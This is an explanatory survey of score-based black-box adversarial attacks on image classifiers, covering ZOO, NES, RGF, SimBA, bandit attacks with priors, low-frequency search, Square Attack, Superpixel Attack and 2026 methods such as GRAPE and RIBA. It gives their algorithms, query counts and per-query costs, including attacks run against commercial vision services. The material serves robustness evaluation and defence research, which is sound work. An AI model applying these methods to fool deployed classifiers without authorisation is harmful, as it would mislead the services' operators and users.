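# Query-efficient black-box adversarial attacks: output diversification and prior-guided search

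## What can a black-box attacker see, and why does unguided search need so many queries?

A black-box adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The attacker cannot see inside the model and can only send it inputs and read the outputs. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which take an image and return a class such as "bagel" or "grand piano", often with a score for every class. A query is one input together with the output the model returns, and the target model is the model under attack.

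In 2017, a black-box attack on a large classifier took hundreds of thousands of queries per image. By 2019, unguided methods needed around a thousand, and guided methods, which choose better directions for changing the image, needed a few hundred. The guidance can come from regularities in images, from the gradient of a second model, or from how a second model's outputs vary. How much guidance helps depends on how poorly the search performs without it, which depends mostly on the dimension of the input.

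### Adversarial examples, budgets and losses

If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class y, an adversarial example is an image x′ close to x that the classifier gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns x′ to any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns x′ to a class t that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because only one of the 999 wrong classes counts as success.

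Two norms can measure how far a changed image is from the original. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The perturbation budget ε caps whichever norm the attacker uses. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value can move by up to a twentieth of its range. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, set an ℓ2 budget of √(0.001·D), where D is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has D = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, so the budget is about 12.3, enough to shift every value by about 0.03.

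A predicted label is a poor guide for a search, because it stays the same under almost every small change and then flips. The attacker therefore works with a loss, a number that moves gradually as the image does. A common choice is the margin loss. Write s(x′, j) for the score that the target returns for class j. For an untargeted attack the margin loss is

L(x′) = max{ s(x′, j) : j ≠ y } − s(x′, y),

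which is negative as long as the true class leads and turns positive when another class overtakes it. For a targeted attack it is

L(x′) = s(x′, t) − max{ s(x′, j) : j ≠ t }.

Papers define this loss differently. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that puts 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks into one code base, reverses the sign and minimises the loss. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the logarithms of the class probabilities as scores, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the logarithm reduces that dominance while keeping the classes in order. Some attacks lower the probability of the true class instead of using the margin. From here on, L is a quantity that the attacker wants to raise.

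### Four kinds of access

Only a white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of L with respect to the image. This gradient is a list of D numbers that measure how fast the loss changes with each pixel value.

In a score-based attack, the target returns class scores or probabilities. In a hard-label attack, which many papers call decision-based, it returns only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example without querying the target. The attacker makes it for a surrogate model, which does a similar task and whose parameters are fully known, and hopes that it fools the target too. Zheng and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box, though some surveys list them separately.

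Cheng and colleagues point out that a pure transfer attack cannot adjust if the surrogate's gradient leads to a region where the target still classifies the input correctly. Chen and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Examples made on a substitute network succeeded in at most 11.5% of targeted attacks, compared with 96.8% for their own attack, which used the target's scores. However, the substitute was weak, since its training began from only 150 images.

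Commercial services often fall between these types. As Ilyas and colleagues described them in 2018, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a handful of top labels, and the scores did not sum to one, while Google Photos labeled pictures without giving any scores. The same paper's targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, give a rough measure of how much harder an attack becomes with less information. When the attacker saw all the probabilities, the attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With only the top label, success was 90% and the median was about 2.7 million, though later hard-label algorithms need far fewer queries. The rest of this discussion assumes that the attacker sees scores.

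### The attack that black-box attackers imitate

With the gradient in hand, the usual white-box attack is projected gradient ascent, which the literature calls projected gradient descent, or PGD, whichever way the loss runs. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η·sₜ).

Here η is the step size, sₜ is the step direction, and Π is the projection that brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For an ℓ2 budget, sₜ is the gradient scaled to length one, and the projection shrinks the accumulated change to length ε. For an ℓ∞ budget, sₜ is the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and the projection clips each value to within ε of its original value. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) uses one rule for both cases, in which sₜ is the unit-norm vector with the largest inner product with the gradient.

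A black-box attacker can run the same loop with an estimate in place of the gradient. A natural measure of the estimate's quality is its cosine similarity with the true gradient, which is the inner product of the two after scaling both to length one. To first order, an ℓ2 step of length η along a unit vector raises the loss by η times the length of the gradient times this cosine. A cosine of 0.1 therefore gives a tenth of the progress that a white-box attacker makes with a step of the same length. Ilyas and colleagues defined the problem as using a limited number of queries to find the unit vector whose expected inner product with the gradient is largest.

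An inaccurate gradient estimate can be enough for an attack to succeed. The same paper tested single ℓ∞ steps of size 0.05, using the true gradient signs for a random 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. These steps changed the predicted class of more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. About half of the random signs were correct by chance, so the steps agreed with the gradient on about 60% of the coordinates.

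### Four ways to search without guidance

All unguided score-based attacks rest on one measurement. Pick a direction u of length one and a small distance σ, and compare the loss at two points:

(L(x + σu) − L(x)) / σ ≈ u · ∇L(x).

The left side takes two queries to compute, and the right side is the slope of the loss along u. This doesn't measure the slope along any of the D − 1 independent directions at right angles to u in a D-dimensional image. Making σ smaller brings the measurement closer to the true slope until rounding errors and noise in the scores dominate. The attacks below differ in which directions they measure and how they use the slopes.

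The most literal approach is to measure every coordinate. Chen and colleagues built ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation (optimisation from function values alone), on the symmetric difference

ĝᵢ = (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only pixel value i and h is 0.0001. Each coordinate costs two queries. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so D is 268,203 and one full gradient costs 536,406 queries, before the attacker has moved at all. The one-sided difference, which reuses the loss at the unchanged image, still takes 268,204.

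Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient for only 128 coordinates at a time, using 256 queries per batch. They update those 128 values with the Adam optimiser, then repeat with another batch. On Inception-v3 they also restricted the change to a coarse 32 by 32 grid, which they then enlarged to full size. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds, which took up to 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes per image. In one hard case, a photograph of a bagel was first classified as a "grand piano" after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

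Natural evolution strategies, NES, replaces coordinates by random directions that touch every pixel at once. Ilyas and colleagues draw n vectors uᵢ of Gaussian noise, evaluate the loss on both sides of the image along each, and average:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

A direction along which the loss rises steeply enters the sum with a large positive weight, and one along which it falls enters with its sign reversed. The expected value of this estimate is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is L averaged over Gaussian noise around the image. The pairing matters in practice because the single-sided term L(x + σu)·u/σ contains L(x)·u/σ, which averages to zero but is very large when σ is small. Subtracting the opposite point cancels it exactly. Each estimate takes 2n queries, and the attacker then takes one PGD step along its sign. This method produced the median of 11,550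 queries above, when earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers needed millions.

Random gradient-free estimation, RGF, is nearly the same thing with cheaper bookkeeping. The attacker draws q random directions and compares each one with the unchanged image:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ [(L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)) / σ] · uᵢ.

RGF uses the same L(x) in all q comparisons, so an estimate takes q + 1 queries, whereas NES needs 2q for the same number of directions. In 2019 tests by Cheng and colleagues, which used untargeted ℓ2 attacks and q = 50, RGF needed an average of 1,309 queries against Inception-v3 and NES needed 1,718. Against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, RGF averaged 673 and NES 969. One likely reason is that RGF queries one new point per direction instead of two, though the two methods also draw their noise differently.

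The estimator predates its use in attacks. Papers usually credit Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, who circulated their analysis of it in 2011 and published it in 2017, but the survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that the underlying idea is much older. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, still give this formula as the one that score-based attackers widely use.

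SimBA, the Simple Black-box Attack, does not estimate the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses a fixed set of directions that are perpendicular to each other and have length one. In the simplest set, each direction changes one pixel value.

1. Draw a direction u from the set at random, without putting it back.
2. Query x′ + αu, where x′ is the current image and α a fixed step size. If the loss has risen, keep the step.
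3. Otherwise query x′ − αu, and keep that step if the loss has risen.
4. If neither helped, discard u and draw again.

The loss is the negative of the true class's probability. Each round takes one or two queries, and Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. For ResNet-50, they found that 73% of single-pixel directions gave an improvement with a positive or a negative step.

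Because the directions are orthogonal, no later step undoes an earlier one, and after T rounds the change has an ℓ2 norm of at most √T·α. A larger step size α reaches the decision boundary in fewer rounds but increases the norm faster, and halving α allows four times as many rounds within the same norm limit.

In untargeted attacks with α = 0.2, SimBA fooled ResNet-50 on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with an average of 1,665 queries and a median of 944. The average is higher because a minority of images need far more queries. Targeted attacks succeeded every time, with an average of 7,899 queries.

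| Attack | Directions behind one update | Queries per update |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO with a full gradient | all D coordinates, both ways | 2D |
| ZOO as run in 2017 | 128 coordinates, both ways | 256 |
| NES | n random directions, both ways | 2n |
| RGF | q random directions and the unchanged image | q + 1 |
| SimBA | one direction from an orthogonal set | 1 or 2 |

Query totals from different papers are not directly comparable, so the numbers above are not a sound basis for ranking these methods. For NES against ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues report an average of 28,174 queries at 85.4% success, while Cheng and colleagues, in the same year and also with an ℓ2 measure, report 969 at 98.4%. Guo and colleagues ran NES with its default settings. Cheng and colleagues stopped every attack at 10,000 queries, averaged over successes only, and allowed a fairly generous budget. Any of these choices can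 change an average substantially.

### What a query costs

The most obvious reason to count queries is that they cost money. In 2019 Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images for its vision service. At that price, one full coordinate-wise gradient for an Inception-sized image would have cost about $805, and an average RGF attack about $2. Clarifai, another image-recognition service, charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 images after the first 2,500, so Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million-query attack would cost $2,400. These costs determine which attacks are practical outside a laboratory. Guo and colleagues ran their attack on Google Cloud Vision, trying to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. They succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries each, a limit of $7.50 per image.

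Time and rate limits also restrict how many queries an attacker can make. Chen and colleagues attacked a model on their own graphics card, where each evaluation took tens of milliseconds. A remote service adds network delay and may cap the number of requests per minute. Such a cap can stop a method that needs 30,000 queries but allow one that needs 300. The operator may also notice an attacker who sends thousands of near-copies of one picture from one account.

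A defence can be useful without making an attack impossible if it raises the number of queries the attack needs. Javeri and colleagues give the attacker a fixed query budget and try to make a successful attack require more queries than that. Their wrapper leaves the top class unchanged but slightly alters the other information in the returned probabilities, so that the attacker's gradient estimates point away from the real gradient. Many earlier defences instead add random noise to the model's outputs, which an attacker can average out by making more queries.

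A black-box attacker may also be an evaluator who wants to know how robust a model is when its owner will not release the weights. Without the weights, the evaluator cannot backpropagate through the model and must rely on queries. A successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but a failed attack does not show that none exists, because the search may have been too inefficient to find one. Failure is therefore more informative when the attack is more query-efficient.

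### Why dimension is the obstacle

Suppose the attacker knows nothing about the gradient and uses RGF with q directions of length one, each equally likely to point anywhere in D dimensions. How well does the estimate line up with the gradient? Only the direction of the gradient matters, so let g be the gradient scaled to length one. For very small σ the finite differences become exact slopes, and up to a constant factor the estimate is

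ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ (uᵢ · g) uᵢ.

The squared components of a unit vector along any D perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, each squared component averages 1/D, because no axis is special. One of the axes can be g itself, so (uᵢ · g)² averages 1/D for each direction uᵢ. The inner product of ĝ with g is the mean of these squares over the q directions, so its expectation is also 1/D.

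The estimate also has a length, most of which is useless sideways movement. Its expected squared length is

E‖ĝ‖² = (1/q²) · [q/D + q(q − 1)/D²].

The first term in the bracket comes from each direction multiplied by itself and the second from the q(q − 1) pairs of different directions. Dividing the squared expected inner product, 1/D², by this expected squared length gives the squared alignment:

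q / (D + q − 1).

A theorem by Cheng and colleagues gives the error of the RGF estimate for any way of drawing unit directions, and it yields the same value when the directions are drawn uniformly. Strictly, the theorem's formula is a ratio of two averages rather than the average squared cosine, but the difference hardly matters when q is far below D. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other, so the squared cosine is close to the sum of the q values (uᵢ · g)², and that sum averages q/D.

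For a 224 by 224 colour image, q = 50 gives q/(D + q − 1) = 50/150,577, or about 0.00033, and the cosine is the square root of that, about 0.018. A step estimated from 50 queries therefore makes under 2% of the progress of a step along the true gradient. A cosine of 0.1 requires a ratio of 0.01, which takes about 1,520 directions. The table gives the same calculation for three common input sizes.

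| Input | D | Cosine at q = 50 | Directions for a cosine of 0.1 | Directions for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 0.127 | 31 | 1,024 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 0.018 | 1,520 | 50,176 |
| 299 × 299 colour | 268,203 | 0.014 | 2,709 | 89,401 |

The cosine grows only with the square root of q, so doubling it takes about four times as many queries. The small images in the first row are much easier to attack, which is consistent with experimental results. SimBA's targeted attacks took an average of 322 queries on CIFAR-10 and 7,899 on ImageNet, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes, which must account for some of the gap.

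An attacker gains little by taking many inaccurate steps instead of a few accurate ones. Suppose the attacker takes T steps of length η, each from q fresh directions, and the gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout. Progress along the gradient adds up to about T·η·√(q/D). The components perpendicular to the gradient point in different directions and partly cancel, so their total length is only about η·√T. The cosine between the accumulated change and the gradient is then about √(qT/D), which depends on the total number of directions tried and not on how the attacker divides them into steps. SimBA scales in nearly the same way. A random unit direction has an average absolute inner product of about √(2/(πD)) with the gradient, and choosing the better sign each time gives a cosine of about √(2T/(πD)) after T rounds, or 0.065 for 1,000 rounds on a 224 by 224 image.

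The attacks work despite these tiny numbers. The main reason seems to be that the budget is large compared with the distance to the nearest misclassified input. A white-box attack that Chen and colleagues ran on Inception-v3 changed the class with an average ℓ2 change of 0.37. The budget of Cheng and colleagues for an input of that size is 16.4, about 44 times as much, so an attacker can waste nearly all of the movement and still succeed.

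The published averages roughly fit this reasoning. RGF averages 1,309 queries on Inception-v3, which at 50 directions a step is about 26 steps, each of length 2. By the reasoning above, these steps add up to a change of length 10 or so with a cosine of 0.07, which moves the image about 0.7 along the gradient. That is the same order as the 0.37 that the white-box attack needed. The check is only rough, since the images differed and real losses curve, but it suggests that halving ε doubles the cosine the attacker needs and therefore quadruples the number of queries.

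A better unguided estimator would probably not help much either. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, reports that for convex functions, any method that evaluates the function at pairs of points needs a number of queries at least proportional to the dimension in the worst case. Neural network losses are not convex, so the result does not carry over directly, but Ilyas and colleagues prove in *Prior Convictions* that NES is close to optimal for an attacker who starts with no information about the gradient.

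The factor 1/D depends on that condition, because it comes from treating the gradient as equally likely to lie along any axis. If the attacker can draw the uᵢ from a distribution that leans even slightly towards the gradient, the average of (uᵢ · g)² rises above 1/D. With D at 150,528, a single direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 captures as much of the gradient as about 1,500 random directions do on average.

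## What does an attacker know about the gradient without a second model?

An attacker who has never seen the target's gradient can still expect that neighbouring pixels will tend to have similar gradient values and that the gradient will be similar before and after a small step. Attacks that use such regularities need no second model. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues arrived at these regularities after first asking how much unguided estimators could still be improved.

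### Why NES is hard to beat without a prior

Each finite difference along a direction uᵢ gives the attacker one number, the inner product uᵢ · g, where g is again the gradient scaled to length one. Stack q directions as the rows of a matrix A and the q results in a vector y. Everything the attacker has learned is then

A g = y.

These are q equations in D unknowns, with q in the tens or hundreds and D above 100,000, so countless gradients fit them. The least-squares method picks the shortest one,

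ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ y,

whereas NES, up to a constant factor, computes

ĝ = Aᵀ y.

The two differ only by the inverse of AAᵀ. The entries of AAᵀ are the inner products between the directions. Random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so AAᵀ is close to the identity and multiplying by its inverse changes little.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that the gap between the two estimates' inner products with g shrinks roughly as √(q/D). Their explicit constants are too loose to help at realistic sizes. For D = 300,000 and q = 100, their bound on the gap is 1.25, but the inner product of the least-squares estimate with g can never exceed 1. The claim still holds at those sizes. By standard results on random matrices, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ lie within about 4% of 1, so the two inner products also differ by about 4%.

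Least squares is the best an uninformed attacker can do. The part of the gradient that is perpendicular to all q directions does not affect the measurements. If every gradient is as likely as its mirror image, the best guess for that part is zero, and the shortest solution sets it to zero. The paper cites a similar 1994 result by Ron Meir, which shows that the shortest of all estimates that fit the measurements exactly has the smallest variance.

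The argument fails if some gradients are more likely than others. An attacker who knows which ones are more likely can guess a better value than zero for the unmeasured part, or can measure along directions where the gradient is likely to be large. Ilyas and colleagues therefore restate the attacker's goal as maximising the expected inner product given prior information. This information can be crude, since their one-step attacks worked on most images even when most of the gradient signs were random.

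The same paper found no significant sparsity in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images on Inception-v3, using single pixels, wavelets or principal components as the building blocks. If the gradients were sparse, meaning that a few large components held most of their length, compressive sensing could recover them from far fewer than D measurements.

### Gradients change slowly in time and in space

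The two regularities that did work both concern similarity. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and they stayed clearly correlated even for steps of ℓ2 length 4, about the size of a whole perturbation budget. An estimate from one step is therefore nearly as good at the next. Ilyas and colleagues call this a time-dependent prior.

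The data-dependent prior in *Prior Convictions* is that nearby pixels have similar gradient values. To test this, the paper divides each gradient into square tiles, replaces the values in each tile with their average, and compares the result with the original. The cosine similarity between the two stayed relatively high even for large tiles. An attacker can therefore search for one value per tile and colour channel. With the 6-by-6-pixel tiles used in the paper's attacks, this divides the number of unknowns by 36.

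Restricting the search to a subspace reduces the number of queries only if the subspace's share of the gradient's squared length is larger than its share of the dimensions. Suppose the attacker draws random directions from a d-dimensional subspace of the full D-dimensional space, and the subspace contains a share s of the gradient's squared length. These directions have an average squared cosine of s/d with the gradient, compared with 1/D for directions from the full space, so the number of queries falls by a factor of about s·D/d. For 6 by 6 tiles, d/D is 1/36, so the restriction helps only if the cosine between the tiled gradient and the original is above 1/6. No direction in the subspace can have a cosine above √s with the gradient.

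### An attack that carries its guess along

NES discards its gradient estimate after every step. Ilyas and colleagues replaced NES with an algorithm from bandit optimisation, the study of games in which a player chooses an action each round and learns only the loss from that action. Here the action is a guess v at the gradient, which the attacker keeps and corrects throughout the attack. One round of the ℓ2 version goes as follows.

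1. Move the image a fixed distance along v and project it back into the budget.
2. Draw a random vector u and form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
3. Query the target a small distance ε′ along each variant, which takes two queries.
4. Compute Δ = [L(x + ε′(v + δu)) − L(x + ε′(v − δu))] / (δε′) · u.
5. Replace v by v + ηΔ, where η is a learning rate.

If the loss rises more along v + δu, the guess turns towards u, and otherwise it turns away. To first order, Δ equals 2(u · ∇L)u, which is what a single pair of NES queries would give. NES averages many such pairs before it takes a step, whereas the bandit attack takes a step after each pair and accumulates the results in v. For ℓ∞ budgets, the update in step 5 is multiplicative, which keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. To use the spatial prior, the attacker stores v on the coarse grid and enlarges it for each query.

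These 2018 results come from untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Average queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ2 | Failures, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandit, time prior only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandit, both priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

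The averages understate the gain, because the bandit attack also solves hard images that NES never does, and these take many queries. On the images that NES solved, the full bandit attack needed an average of 703 queries under ℓ∞ and 999 under ℓ2, while NES needed 2.5 and 2.9 times as many. With the time prior alone, the bandit attack needed 1,214 and 2,421, so under ℓ2 most of the saving comes from the coarse grid.

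The time prior has a modest effect, probably in part because the perturbed image already contains the sum of all earlier steps, so NES never starts entirely from scratch.

The bandit attack's advantage over NES also held on two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, with settings tuned only on Inception-v3. The exception was VGG16 under ℓ2, where the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%, although the bandit attack's successes took half as many queries on average.

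### Searching among low frequencies

Tiles are a crude way to represent smoothness because they have hard edges. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) uses the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves and is the basis of JPEG compression. JPEG works because low frequencies carry most of what makes a photograph recognisable. Guo and colleagues reasoned that a network trained on photographs should respond mainly to the same frequencies.

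The attacker draws a low-frequency direction by picking random coefficients for the lowest-frequency waves, setting all other coefficients to zero, and transforming the result back into pixels. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis of a 224 by 224 image leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions, or one in 64.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger first added random noise of fixed length to 1,000 images and counted how often ResNet-50's prediction changed. Noise from the lowest eighth of frequencies along each axis changed it most often, and noise from the full space least often. To check whether such a small space still contains good adversarial examples, they then ran a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change. When confined to these 2,352 dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, with changes about 1.6 times as long as in the full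 space. With only 147 dimensions, success fell to 56%.

For black-box attacks, they replaced the Gaussian noise in NES with low-frequency noise and changed nothing else. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and success rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. In this experiment they kept the lower half of the frequencies along each axis, which is a quarter of the dimensions, so the calculation above allows at most a fourfold reduction in queries. The actual reduction was 1.8-fold, which suggests that this quarter holds a little under half of the gradient's squared length. This estimate is rough because the calculation ignores the sign steps that an ℓ∞ attack takes.

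*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies at equal dimension. Low frequencies always worked best, so the small size of the subspace does not alone explain their advantage. This agrees with the condition above, since a random set of frequencies contains, on average, exactly its proportional share of the gradient and so brings no gain. The attacks in the paper followed gradients or transferred from other models instead of using queries, so the evidence about query counts is indirect.

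*GSBA^K* (2025) still uses this idea in a score-based attack that draws its noise from the 9,408 lowest-frequency dimensions of a 224 by 224 image, 6.25% of the total.

### Square Attack

The attacks described so far use prior information to improve their estimate of the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead uses random search, a method from the 1960s that proposes a random change and keeps it if the objective improves. It doesn't estimate a gradient, and it uses prior information only to decide what kinds of random changes to propose.

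1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift every colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square with sides of h pixels.
3. For each colour channel, draw +ε or −ε and give the whole square that shift.
4. Query the target once. Keep the new square if the loss has risen, and otherwise restore the old values.
5. Go back to step 2, with smaller squares as the attack proceeds.

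The squares start at 5% of the image's area, and the attacker halves their area eight times over 10,000 queries. On a 224 by 224 image, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

Apart from clipping to the pixel range, every value in the change stays at the edge of the budget, at +ε or −ε. A linear loss would have its maximum at such a corner, and earlier attacks had found that successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie at one too. Using a single sign per square and channel relies on the same assumption about neighbouring pixels that Ilyas and colleagues made with their tiles, but the squares can lie anywhere instead of on a fixed grid.

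The attack changes squares of pixels because the first layer of a convolutional network slides small square filters over the image, and a filter responds most strongly when the change fills its whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that among all shapes of a given area, those closest to a square contain the most complete windows. With 3 by 3 filters and 36 pixels to change, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 3 by 12 rectangle contains 10, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none.

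The striped start is based on the empirical observation that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such stripes. This does not fit neatly with the low-frequency prior, because the stripes are constant from top to bottom but vary at random from one column to the next, so they include the highest horizontal frequencies that an image can hold.

To see how much each choice contributes, the paper varied them one at a time on ResNet-50, with 1,000 images and ε = 0.05. Every variant succeeded on all images.

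| Pixels changed together | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | independent | random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered at random | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
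| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into squares makes the largest difference. The stripes mainly help with easy images, which is why they more than halve the median but reduce the average by only a fifth. The top row is perhaps the most surprising, since that variant uses no smoothness, squares or stripes, yet needed only 393 queries on average, compared with 727 for the bandit attack on the same model and budget. A good part of Square Attack's efficiency therefore seems to come from staying at the corners of the budget and using a single query per proposal.

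Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack, in its ℓ∞ version, needed an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 0.3% of images. The bandit attack averaged 957 queries with a 3.4% failure rate, and SignHunter, which flips the signs of the change on successively finer pieces of the image, averaged 471 with 1.0%. On VGG16, the median for Square Attack was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

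An ℓ2 budget is harder to work with, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the others. The ℓ2 version moves part of the change from one randomly chosen square to another, which keeps the total ℓ2 norm at ε. Its lead was smaller but still clear. On Inception-v3 images where all the compared attacks succeeded, it averaged 352 queries, compared with 647 for SimBA with cosine waves as its directions.

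Random search also has an advantage on networks whose gradients are flat or misleading near the input. Finite differences measure those local slopes, whereas Square Attack compares the loss at points far apart. On an adversarially trained network that recognises handwritten digits, with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, accuracy was 36.0% under a white-box PGD attack with 100 restarts, 32.4% under the bandit attack, and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack.

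### Regions that follow the picture

Unlike Square Attack, which treats every photograph alike, *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) uses the photograph to decide which pixels change together. Oe and colleagues assume that the best change is roughly constant within a superpixel, a compact group of pixels with similar colours, such as a patch of sky or part of a coat. The attacker begins by adding ε everywhere, then flips the sign of the change in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time, keeping each flip that does not lower the best loss so far. After trying all the regions, the attacker divides the image about four times as finely and starts again.

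A test of the assumption varied how much weight the grouping gave to colour and to distance, with the search procedure unchanged. On a ResNet-18 network, regions that were both compact and uniform in colour gave the highest success rates. Plain squares, the case where only distance counts, had lower success rates.

Oe and colleagues then attacked 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist attacks, with ε = 4/255 and a limit of 1,000 queries. Superpixel Attack beat the best of four baselines, which included Square Attack, by 2.10 percentage points on average. The gain is small but consistent, and it extends to transformers, which relate patches of an image to each other instead of sliding filters over it. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Superpixel Attack had a success rate of 87.28%, compared with 84.64% for Square Attack. With 100 queries, SignHunter led on that model by 50.08% to 47.52%,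 but Superpixel Attack still led on the other 18. The success rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack, so the gain is larger as a share of the images it had classified correctly. They ran each attack with a single random seed.

### Modelling the loss from past queries

Random search uses each query result only to accept or reject a proposal, then discards it. Two attacks from 2026 instead store every result and use them all to fit a model of the loss.

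*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses a Gaussian process as its model, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar values. A distribution over smooth functions also gives a distribution over their slopes, so the attacker can compute an expected gradient and its uncertainty without measuring any slope directly. The attack first makes five queries at points that reduce the uncertainty of the gradient as much as possible. It then takes up to 30 steps, updating the model after each one.

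GRAPE's new element is that it ranks directions by how much they are expected to improve the loss if they do improve it. An earlier method picked the direction most likely to improve the loss, however slight the improvement. Suppose the estimated slope is 2 with a standard deviation of 1 along one direction, and 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 along another. Both have a 97.7% chance of improving the loss, but GRAPE ranks the first higher because its expected gain if the loss improves is 2.05, compared with 0.21 for the second.

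GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 341 on CIFAR-10. The best baseline needed 719 and 1,123, and random sampling 1,971 and 3,222. Suwandi and Yin compared it only with random sampling and other forms of Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that use such a model to choose queries. Those baselines shared the same Gaussian process, so the experiment mostly tests the direction rule and provides little evidence about the prior. The perturbation budgets were also large, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10. Square Attack averages 147 queries against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, less than a sixth of GRAPE's budget against the same architecture. The two networks came from different training runs, but these results provide no evidence that a general assumption of smoothness can replace specific knowledge about images.

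The figure of 147 comes from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), which introduces an attack called RIBA. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, and here the reward is the margin loss computed from log-probabilities. RIBA has two parts, a critic and an actor, which are both trained from scratch for each image. The critic, a network with a single hidden layer of six units, learns from all the queries so far to predict the reward of any perturbation. The actor stores a mean and a spread for every pixel value, draws perturbations from them, and adjusts the means and spreads to increase the reward the critic predicts. After each query, the critic is updated 40 times and the actor 120 times, without further queries.

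On CIFAR-10, RIBA assumes little about images. On ImageNet, it uses the coarse grid, computing the perturbation at 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarging it. The table shows its results alongside Square Attack's.

| Target and budget | RIBA, average | RIBA, median | Square Attack, average | Square Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 107 | 50 | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | 239 | 66 | 221 | 31 |
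| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | 311 | 79 | 204 | 102 |

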